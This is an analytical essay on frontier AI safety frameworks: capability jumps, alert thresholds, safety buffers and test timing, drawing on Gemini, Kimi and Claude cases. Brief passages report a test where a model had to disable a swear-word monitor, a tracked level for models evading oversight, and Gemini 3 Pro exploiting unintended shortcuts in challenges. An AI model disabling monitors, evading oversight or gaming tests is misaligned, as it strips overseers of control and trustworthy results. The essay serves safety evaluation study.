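A pass mark can also create a jump in the reported results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises evenly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If a benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold, the result flips from 0 to 1 at a single point.

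Schaeffer's team found that most of the possible cases of emergence in BIG-Bench used either multiple-choice scoring or exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they switched to measures that give partial credit, such as the number of edits needed to correct the answer, the curves became smoother and easier to predict. Another remedy is to take many more samples. Model A completes the long task about once in 2,200 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts will almost certainly show a success rate of zero.

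The danger can still jump even when a measure of capability rises smoothly. If an attack needs 20 correct steps in a row, the risk follows the last column of the table. Shah and colleagues concede that the non-linear measure is often the one that matters in use. They add that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump, and that some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have no straightforward smooth measure.

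A smooth measure is useful only if it can forecast the abrupt one. If specialists can list the steps of a dangerous task beforehand, testers can score each step from model A onwards and estimate when models will be able to complete the whole task. But the forecast will be sensitive to small errors. If testers estimate accuracy per step at 96% when it is 98%, they will expect the model to complete a 20-step task 44% of the time instead of 67%.

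### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They agreed that exact matching can disguise gradual gains, but pointed out that sudden gains also occur on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. They also found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already falling in small models whose scores were near chance, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise sharply.

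Later studies found jumps on continuous measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined copies of models saved partway through training, recording each copy's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. Both improved abruptly once the loss fell below a threshold. A tester who knows the threshold can anticipate the jump, but the obvious way to learn the threshold is to have watched an earlier model pass it.

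The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions where Schaeffer's team drew the line between smooth and sudden gains. It gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, a series that does not count as emergent by the team's criterion. If the alert threshold were 60% and the critical level 80%, the last model would pass both at once.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained to add numbers fell into two clusters on a continuous measure of error, even though they differed only in the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. If large models behave like this, the average over many training runs could rise smoothly while each run either gains the ability or doesn't. Suppose the share of runs that gain it rises from 10% to 30% as inputs grow. The average would rise gradually,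 but a developer that trains only one or two models of the largest size could see the ability go from completely absent to completely present. Nobody has shown that this happens with dangerous capabilities in the largest models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, but it also covers only small models.

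Forecasting is still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports little consensus on how to predict scores on practical tasks from smaller models, and notes that a better metric removes some jumps but not others. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls such predictions a challenge even with carefully built metrics, partly because tasks scale in such different ways.

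*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. When researchers control the training conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in computation. Outside such experiments, post-training produces large differences between models that used similar amounts of computation. The paper therefore estimates the level that the best models reach for a given amount of computation, rather than the level of a typical model. A safety buffer needs this kind of forecast because many models will exceed the average.

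### Whether other weaknesses contain the danger

The evidence for smooth progress is strongest for averages over many tasks, so a jump in one dangerous domain remains possible. Shah and colleagues rely on the model's other weaknesses to limit the harm from such a jump.

Suppose a hypothetical attack has two stages. A model finds a usable software flaw in 10% of attempts, and when it finds one, it completes the rest of the intrusion 20% of the time, so it succeeds in 2% of attempts. If it suddenly starts finding flaws in 90% of attempts, its success rate rises to 18%, and it can't exceed 20% without improving at the second stage. But if a skilled criminal handles the second stage and succeeds 80% of the time, the same improvement in the model raises their joint success rate from 8% to 72%.

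A developer could therefore justify a smaller allowance for capability jumps when the risk comes from a model acting alone, if the developer also tracks the skill whose weakness limits the model. For misuse by skilled people, the developer needs a separate trend for the dangerous skill and a record of how far off past predictions of that skill were.

### Proposed causes of a future break

Past trends would be a poor guide if something about future AI made jumps in capability more likely. Shah and colleagues take the argument from threshold effects most seriously. For example, a model might gain many abilities at once when its reasoning becomes coherent enough.

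Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is a small precedent. In Wei and colleagues' examples, it did better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Shah and colleagues point out that this threshold is just where performance with the technique overtakes performance without it, and that average performance with the technique improves smoothly. Ruan and colleagues' results support this, since they could use weaker models to predict the technique's benefit to larger models on a set of mathematics problems.

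The reply to the concern about thresholds in general is that other technologies also have thresholds, yet progress in them rarely jumps. This may be right, but it relies on the same historical record as the argument from heavily funded research, so the two arguments should not count as separate evidence.

Besides feedback loops, Yudkowsky lists cascades, insight and unknown unknowns as reasons to expect abrupt progress. Shah and colleagues do not expect these to cause jumps relative to inputs either, though it is hard to see how anyone could establish this for unknown unknowns. Shah and colleagues still urge caution because no theory rules out jumps, and they accept that new elicitation methods could produce larger jumps than studies of scale alone suggest.

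### The dispute over past GPT releases

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised Google DeepMind for stating its assumptions but did not think approximate continuity was a safe one. He argued that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps to an outsider, and he expected bigger ones. He also asked how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption. He doubted that smooth growth in capabilities would lead to smooth changes in behaviour, because a model may abruptly change what it does once a new strategy becomes workable.

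One of the paper's authors replied that those releases fall well within their definition of continuity, and that they intend their approach to handle larger jumps. The author suggested that a release can look like a leap to users even when the developer has watched the capability rise gradually. The author also acknowledged that they could be wrong about jumps.

The reply makes the assumption easier to believe but less useful for periodic testing. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 counts as continuous, approximate continuity allows a near-total jump in Hindsight Neglect scores from one release to the next.

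The point about perspective seems correct, and it means developers have an advantage over everyone else. A company can test small models and unfinished versions of large ones, so it may have dozens of points on a curve. A regulator or outside evaluator who sees only the released models may have two points.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the new model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had removed material about cyber attacks from the training data to limit misuse. A version trained without that precaution solved 90.5%.

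K3 was only a few months old. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% for hacking ability in a British and American study, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

Approximate continuity concerns how capability grows with inputs, not time, so a rise of 48 points in a few months is not necessarily a discontinuity. Moonshot has disclosed little about those inputs. Its launch post on Kimi, its product site, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company did not say how much larger. He also reports that, according to Moonshot, hacking skill rose steadily as post-training grew. If so, the rise was fast but not discontinuous.

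Knowing how much post-training computation Moonshot used for the newer model could settle much of the question. The version without the data removal is the fairer comparison with K3, because the removal was a safeguard. Between K3 and that version, the odds of solving a task rose from about 1:2 to about 9.5:1, a factor of 19. Suppose, for illustration, that on the earlier trend the odds doubled whenever post-training computation doubled. If Moonshot used 19 times as much computation as for K3, the model is exactly on the trend. If it used only twice as much, the model is more than three doublings ahead of the trend, which would count as a jump.

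Computation would not be the whole story, though. Anyone judging the case would also need to know:

- **How the training data changed.** Moonshot traced the skill to security content in its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, according to Maier. If K3.1 Pro practised on many more such tasks than K3 did, the input that matters most for hacking grew faster than the total.
- **Whether both models took the test under the same conditions.** The 90.5% counts a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, that would mean about 54% per attempt. Part of the gain would be an artefact if K3 had fewer tries or weaker tools.
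- **What the versions in between scored.** Two endpoints cannot confirm a steady rise.

The company's coding results suggest that a broad measure would have given little warning of the change in hacking. On Moonshot's test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro, multiplying the odds of success by about 1.2. The equivalent factor for the released model's hacking score is about 8.5. The comparison is rough because the same improvement may affect the two scores differently, but a developer that watched only the coding score would probably have expected a modest change in hacking.

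Outside testing supports the high score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it judges that the gap has broadly held, so K3.1 Pro arrived roughly when expected. But the institute also ranks the gains two closed models made in spring 2026 among the largest it has seen on long offensive tasks. Some of K3.1 Pro's apparently sudden improvement may be an open model catching up with those gains a few months later.

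Even if the inputs turn out to explain everything, a developer would still have to count the right ones. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so a company that scheduled its full tests by the computation in its main training runs would have recorded no growth between the two models.

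## Setting the alert threshold and acting when it is reached

Smooth progress helps a developer only if the alert threshold is in the right place. In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in February 2026, Google DeepMind stated that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. But Google describes its critical levels in words, so someone has to turn those descriptions into tests and decide which results count as an alert.

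### From words to tests

Under the definition Google used in August 2025, a model reached the critical level for cyber uplift if it could help attackers cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). To find out how far AI could reduce such costs, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. Its researchers split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final damage. One or two specialists per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

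Suppose an attack costs $1 million: $500,000 for building tools, $300,000 for staying hidden and $200,000 for everything else. A model that builds the tools for free halves the cost. Reaching the critical level, a tenfold reduction, would require saving $900,000, which is possible only with large savings in all three areas. A test of tool building alone could therefore never show that a model had reached that level, though it could justify an alert.

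Google identified four skills that such attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. It assembled 48 (later 50) practice challenges from an outside company, ranging in difficulty from college student to experienced professional level. Cybersecurity specialists review the results, including records of individual attempts, before deciding whether a model has reached the critical level.

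Expert judgement matters even more for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Specialists look for bottlenecks, meaning steps that are complex and crucial to an attack. Multiple-choice questions test only knowledge, so Google DeepMind also asked 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, to test how much Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model built for long reasoning, would help at each stage. The experts estimated how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their assessment and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for an alert.

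Such estimates are hard to convert into a threshold. Suppose one expert thinks a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%, and another thinks it rises from 10% to 20%. They agree that the chance doubles, but the added risk is ten times larger in the second expert's estimate. Google's critical level for CBRN used to require a "substantial increase in ability", which fits a relative measure such as doubling. The current level requires additional expected harm, which depends on the increase in percentage points.

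For AI research, Google does not model the harm quantitatively, because the dangers are abstract and there is no historical data on them. It runs five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and compares the model's results with a human-written solution, which counts as 1. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27, and Google judged all three below the alert threshold. A threshold above the human score may be reasonable, since the tasks require less background than real research and are easier for a model. But Google did not state the threshold alongside these scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the models are to it.

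Other developers have the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published safety frameworks, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging.

### Measuring progress before the first success

Google DeepMind's earlier tests were further from the critical levels. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models for skills such as hacking, persuasion and reasoning about their own situation. In one test, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word, which required noticing and disabling a monitor that blocked swear words. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong said that these tests were meant to model the dangers but were not "at threshold", so a pass would not have justified drastic action.

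Phuong also wanted to estimate how far a failing model was from success. Testers can split a task into smaller ones and use the results to predict performance on the whole task. They can have a person choose the best of several options that the model generates. If those methods fail, they can record a person solving the task and measure the probability the model assigns to that solution. Phuong hoped to combine these methods into one figure, the number of bits of help that a model needs.

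A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A person who picks the best of eight suggestions supplies up to three bits, because 2³ = 8. If the model assigns probability *p* to a correct solution, supplying that solution takes −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose three successive models need 20, 15 and 10 bits of help, and the inputs double from each model to the next. Without help, they would succeed about once in a million attempts, once in 33,000 and once in 1,000. A pass-or-fail test with 50 attempts per model would almost certainly record no successes for any of them. But the help needed falls by five bits per doubling, so if the trend continues, a model will need none after two more doublings. A developer could set the alert threshold at ten bits instead of waiting for the first success.

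The method that uses a human solution can make a model look further from success than it is. A model may give that solution a low probability because it would solve the task in a different way that works just as well.

Google reported its 2025 cyber results as counts of solved challenges, not in bits. A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and Google increased the number of attempts for newer models to detect abilities that appear only rarely. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, 53% with 75 and 87% with 200. More attempts therefore make an early alert more likely.

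They also make the trend harder to interpret. Google acknowledges that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from larger attempt budgets, longer step limits and better tools than earlier generations, and it prioritizes measuring the newest models accurately over keeping results comparable. That is the right priority for judging how close the current model is to the critical level. But a developer should also run the new model under the old conditions to estimate how fast its models are improving.

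### Skills that should appear first

Most of these tests measure precursors, which are skills that should appear before the dangerous one. The dangerous activity must require the precursor, and models must acquire it early enough to leave time for a response.

The same test can meet the first condition for one danger and fail it for another. Google DeepMind used hacking challenges from Phuong and colleagues to judge whether a model could carry out attacks by itself. It warned that these challenges could not rule out that a model had reached the critical level for helping human attackers, because the model might give significant help with phases of an attack that the challenges did not cover.

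Barnett and Thiergart focus on the second condition. The table shows what a wider buffer or more frequent tests would do when the warning comes in time, as developers hope, and in the two failures that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

| Case | Wider buffer | More frequent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in time | Not needed | Not needed |
| Gap smaller than expected | Helps if an earlier sign exists | Help if the gap is longer than the response time |
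| No precursor beforehand | Does not help | Do not help |

Suppose a developer tests every four months, needs two months to put safeguards in place, and expects the danger to arrive eight months after the precursor. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, so the developer detects it four months later and has four months left to respond.

If the gap is five months, only one month is left. Testing every two months would leave three, which is enough. But if the gap is six weeks, even daily tests would leave too little time. The developer would have to either prepare safeguards before any alert or widen the buffer by setting the alert at an easier skill or a lower score. A wider buffer means more alerts for models that are still far from dangerous.

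Neither remedy works if there is no earlier sign, as when one improvement produces both the precursor and the dangerous ability. A model might also become dangerous without developing any known precursor. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that people miss. Lowering the pass mark on a test of laboratory knowledge might not reveal that ability.

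When the risk is misuse, a thorough test of the dangerous capability itself can still catch such a model before release, if the testers have thought of the route to misuse and the weights are secure. Safeguards that do not depend on an alert would also help.

Barnett and Thiergart show that the third case is possible, but not how common it is. Google's record in cyber so far looks like the first case. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold by the summer of 2025, and in February 2026 Google DeepMind still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the critical level. If both judgements were right, the warning came at least six months ahead of the danger. However, this is only one domain, and Google DeepMind made both judgements itself.

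### When tests become too easy

Once models solve nearly all of a test, it no longer measures how far they are from a threshold. By August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 73 of the 76 easy challenges in the older hacking set and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. Google retired that set in November because it added little to the results of the newer tests.

The newer tests also had few unsolved challenges left. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the set covering four skills. Google had expected this and had worked with the same outside company on 13 harder challenges, in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. For example, it might have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, map more of the network and exploit another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13.

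Google took the two results as confirmation that the model was past the alert threshold and below the critical level. But the results are a poor measure of where the model was between those two points, because it scored near the maximum on one test and zero on the other. A model that completes nine-tenths of every new challenge scores zero, just like a model that fails at the first step. Scoring each stage would distinguish the two models, and may be more useful for a buffer than counting completed attacks.

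Comparisons with people can stop distinguishing between models before any model reaches the maximum score on a test. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52% on its virology test and outperformed every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outperformed them all. Testers can still track the raw score, but "better than most experts" no longer separates one leading model from the next.

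Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the CBRN alert threshold. This is compatible with the virology result, since the virology test measures only part of what an attacker needs. But once a model has outscored every expert on a knowledge test, its developer has to use harder open questions or laboratory trials to estimate how far the model is from the critical level. These take longer and rely more on judgement.

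A developer should therefore have the next test ready before the current one saturates, and run both on the same models for a while. If the first model tested on the new one has already saturated the old one, the developer can't tell how progress on one corresponds to progress on the other.

### What happens after an alert

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework allows Google to base an alert threshold on test results, expert assessments and other information. The threshold therefore need not be a single score. When a model reaches it, the procedure is as follows:

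1. Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and analyses the risk, with help from internal and outside experts as needed.
2. It uses the assessment to draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, such as protection for the model's weights, safety training, and monitoring of users.
3. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level, the plan may include a new alert threshold.

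When a model reaches the critical level, Google adds a safety case to its risk assessment, and a governance body must accept the remaining risk before any external release.

The framework's glossary describes a response plan as preparation for future models that may reach the critical level. The safety buffer exists to allow time for this preparation. But the framework also lets Google wait until a model reaches that level to decide on specific safeguards, because Google cannot always know in advance which will be appropriate. Waiting that long would waste the time the alert was supposed to provide.

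The best defence against a cyber attack may change within months, so a developer has good reason not to fix every detail early. But whatever the final design, it can start building monitoring systems, hiring reviewers and securing the weights at the alert. It can also test the safeguards on the current model, where a failure would be less dangerous. The framework sets no deadline for any of this, so an outsider cannot check whether the response would be finished within the buffer.

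Google has not specifically committed to telling governments about an alert. It aims to share information with them if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It has, however, disclosed several alerts in its model cards and safety reports.

### The Gemini alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google's cyber alert threshold. The table lists the alerts Google reported for its next three leading models.

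| Model and date | Domain | Evidence | Judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges | Critical level not reached | Safeguards and more frequent tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Experts estimated substantial help with some parts of an attack | More study needed to tell whether the model had reached the critical level | Extra safeguards and an internal safety case |
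| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 new ones | Critical level not reached | Continued safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Critical level not reached | Additional tests and continued safeguards |

Google DeepMind responded most cautiously to the CBRN alert. It could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it released the model with precautions in case it had. It added measures to block dangerous answers, and an automated system flagged suspicious use for people to review. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. Security for the model's weights already met the level the framework then required.

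The cyber evidence needed some interpretation. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's specialists read the records and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so they counted them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind also considered the cost of running the model. With that cost included, the version with Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary one, and it showed no higher capability even with a lot of computation. Since the threat model is about making attacks cheaper, a skill that is expensive to use is less dangerous. But the cost of running a model can fall after the test, so a developer that relies on that cost in its assessment should check it again.

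It is hard to tell from these reports where the cyber alert threshold lies. In August, Google counted a model that had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges as having reached the threshold. In November, it wrote that solving 11 brought Gemini 3 Pro over the threshold. The threshold may have moved when Google revised its framework in September, or it may also depend on other evidence.

An alert threshold gives no new warning once successive models have all passed it. The developer can no longer assume that the next model will be safe, and must test each one against the critical level, as Google did with its 13 new challenges. Google could restore some warning by setting a second alert threshold between the first and the critical level, for example at the point where a model completes half the stages of an attack.

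### When to raise the threshold

Raising a threshold after a model has reached it can be justified, even though it looks like cheating. The first test may have been crude, and a closer assessment may show the model is further from danger than the score suggested.

The sum of the buffer's parts shows how far the threshold can move. Suppose the critical level is 80 and the alert threshold is 60, as on the earlier scale, and the developer built the 20-point buffer from 6 points for measurement error, 4 for better elicitation, 5 for growth before the next test, 2 for growth during the response and 3 for a jump. A model scores 63. The developer tests it much more thoroughly, confirms the score and reduces the possible measurement error to 2 points. The buffer now needs only 16 points, so the threshold can rise to 64, just above the model's score.

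The developer could not justify a threshold of 70 in this way, because it would leave a buffer of 10 points when the remaining allowances add up to 16. Testing today's model more accurately does not slow capability growth, so the allowances for growth have to stay. The developer also cannot repeat the adjustment for long, because only 2 points of measurement error remain.

Threat modelling can also justify changing the alert threshold. If specialists discover that an attack requires a skill they had overlooked, the critical level may be higher than they thought, and the alert threshold can rise with it. They should be able to defend the increase with evidence that does not depend on how the latest model scored. If their main reason is that the model set off an alert and nothing bad has happened, the increase defeats the purpose of the alert, which is to warn them before anything bad happens.

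The CBRN alert is the hardest case to judge. After Deep Think reached the alert threshold, Google analyzed the model further and concluded that it had not reached the critical level. In September 2025, Google issued version 3 of its framework, which changed the definition of that level from a substantial increase in an attacker's ability to additional expected harm. Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold in November, although it was newer and did better than Deep Think on some biology tests.

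Good arguments supported the change. Expected harm is closer to what the framework is meant to prevent, and Google had new evidence about it. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and rarely offered enough detail for an attacker to act on. Google also considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the definition, the tests and the model all changed between the two results. Google did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from the new framework. Google could have shown this by reporting results under both frameworks for one generation of models. The change did little immediate harm to safety because Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place.

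The next model's results show why the old measure would still have been useful. Google described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable". Three months later, Google DeepMind described Gemini 3.1 Pro's information as "highly accurate and actionable", though still too incomplete at critical stages. Both models were below the alert threshold. The descriptions suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to it, but they can't be used to measure how much closer.

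### Tracked levels have no alert threshold

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover significant but not severe harm. One covers models that could help attackers with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find and use facts about its own circumstances. A model reaches this second level when Google can no longer rule out that, without added safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

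Google uses early warning evaluations to assess how close a model is to a tracked level, but its framework describes alert thresholds only for critical levels. The CBRN tracked level can serve as an early sign of the critical level above it. The framework has no similar early sign for tracked levels, so a developer following it could get no alert before learning that a model had reached one.

For stealth and situational awareness, this seems to be a step back. Before version 3.1 of the framework, Google treated almost the same capability as an exploratory critical level, and in February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the alert threshold for this level. However, the model solved three situational awareness challenges almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. Two months later, Google reclassified the capability as a tracked level in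 the new framework. Google may still use an alert threshold internally, but the framework no longer describes one.

The lower severity is a reason to accept a smaller buffer for tracked levels, but not to go without one, because safeguards against a model that evades oversight also take time to build. Google promises periodic risk assessments, including assessments of high-risk internal use, but they begin only after a model has reached this level, and a warning would be most useful before then.

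### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. The company designed these safeguards for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous information, and long virology tasks. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that level of help based on the results. It called its decision to apply the safeguards "precautionary and provisional".

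Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached this conclusion and whether such tests measure the real danger. The effect of such doubts depends on the developer's rule for adding safeguards. If the developer adds them only when a score passes a threshold, a test that misses the danger delays them. But if it adds them whenever it cannot rule the danger out, an inconclusive test leads to earlier safeguards and gives the developer a reason to improve the test.

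The second rule makes sense when a mistake in one direction does much more harm than a mistake in the other. Suppose that safeguards would cost a developer and its users $10 million and would prevent a harm that would otherwise cost society $1 billion. The safeguards are worth having once the probability of that harm exceeds 1%. A developer that waited until it thought the harm more likely than not would be using a threshold of 50%, which is far too high.

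Google's practice is closer to Anthropic's than its alert thresholds suggest. It treated Deep Think's CBRN capability in much the same way three months later, and its report on Gemini 3 Pro sets out a general rule that if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. The difference is that Google also had an alert threshold, which was supposed to start the response while the model was still some way below the critical level. With Deep Think, the alert came at the same time as the doubt about the critical level, so the threshold gave no advance warning.

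A developer also cannot drop the alert threshold and rely on ruling out danger in the current model, because a successor with twice the inputs could still pass the critical level before the next full test.

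## Deciding when to test again

The right alert threshold depends on when the next full assessment will happen. A developer can base its timing on the calendar, growth in effective compute, a measured jump in capability, or model releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the common features of companies' policies. The early policies gave specific numbers for these, but most of those numbers have since been removed.

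### What each trigger catches

Suppose a developer fully tests its newest model in January. In February, people outside the company find a better way to use it. In April, the developer releases an update with more post-training, which doubles the model's success at hacking tasks but barely changes its general benchmark scores. In June, it finishes training a successor with five times the effective compute and gives it to staff, three months before the planned release. The table shows when the rules, used alone, would lead to a full test of each change.

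| Change | Every six months | Every 4x in effective compute | Jump on general benchmarks | Every release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better way to use the model (February) | July | None | None, unless the developer repeats the benchmarks with the new method | April, with the update |
| Update that improves hacking (April) | July | None | None | April |
| Successor in use by staff (June) | July | During training | June | By September |

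The six-month rule is the only one that works when nobody has noticed a change or planned a launch. It protects well against improvements made outside the company, such as a tool that makes an old model better at hacking. But if progress speeds up, the test comes too late. The cost is easy to budget for, though some tests will be on models that have hardly changed.

A rule based on effective compute brings the next test forward when training speeds up, and can prompt a test partway through a training run. However, the developer has to count everything that improves a model. Counting only the computation in the main training run would have missed all the growth between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and better prompts and tools are even harder to count. Half-trained models are also harder to test because they haven't yet had the post-training that helps them follow instructions and use tools. Testers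 have to add a rough version of that post-training, or the score will be too low.

The measure of effective compute can also be flawed. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it depended on a model's performance on relevant tasks, so a poor choice of tasks could hide growth.

Benchmarks cost little to run, and they can detect an improvement whether it came from data, algorithms or post-training. They miss narrow gains like the one in April, and they stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. They also detect a jump only after it has happened.

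Testing at every release protects customers from a new model's untested abilities. It doesn't address the risks from staff using the model before release, theft of the weights, or better elicitation afterwards. It also becomes expensive when releases are frequent. A developer that released an update every month would need to run twelve full tests a year and hold each launch until the result came in.

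The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) adds that the timing of tests can depend on planned increases in model size and on whether a deployment is reversible. A developer cannot recall an open release, so the last test before it has to account for years of later elicitation and fine-tuning.

### The early numerical rules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough, but it set no time interval. In May 2024, Google said it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its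 interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold rule.

These multiples are easier to compare as lengths of time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that happened every year, the multiples would correspond to the following intervals.

| Rule | Growth in effective compute | Time to reach it | Calendar limit |
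|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 7.6 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x | 3.8 months | None |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x | 9.8 months | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 7.6 months | 6 months |

At this pace, Anthropic and Google would usually have reached the calendar limit before the effective compute multiples. The multiples would have mattered mainly when a single large training run outpaced the average. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large, so one new generation could easily exceed that threshold.

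Google also intended its safety buffer to be about as long as its test interval. It planned to design early warning evaluations that it was confident a model would pass while still at least a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, short of the critical level. In the sum from the earlier section, this buffer covers growth before the next test but has no separate allowance for a jump or for the time needed to prepare safeguards. To cover that preparation time, Google would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready.

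Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer and a fourfold testing interval. If both figures referred to effective compute, that left a factor of 1.5, or a little more than half a doubling. The earlier worked example allowed three doublings of task length for measurement error, elicitation, response time and a jump. Compute and task length are different scales, but half a doubling seems very little to cover all of that.

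### Why developers removed the numbers

Anthropic has explained its changes most fully. According to the changelog in its current policy, the three-month schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. Testing by the calendar does create this problem, since eight weeks of laboratory work, for example, would take up most of a three-month cycle.

In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. It had found that new research could make specific methods outdated, and it did not think evaluation science was mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed. Instead, its staff had to argue that each model was far enough from the dangerous level, and to estimate informally how much the results would improve with further training and research.

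Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if its effective compute on automated tests in risky domains was at least four times as high as the earlier model's, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of them. If a model met neither condition, the policy didn't require further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still ask for it.

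Anthropic removed the remaining numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version's general reason for being less specific is that AI is developing too quickly for the company to say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

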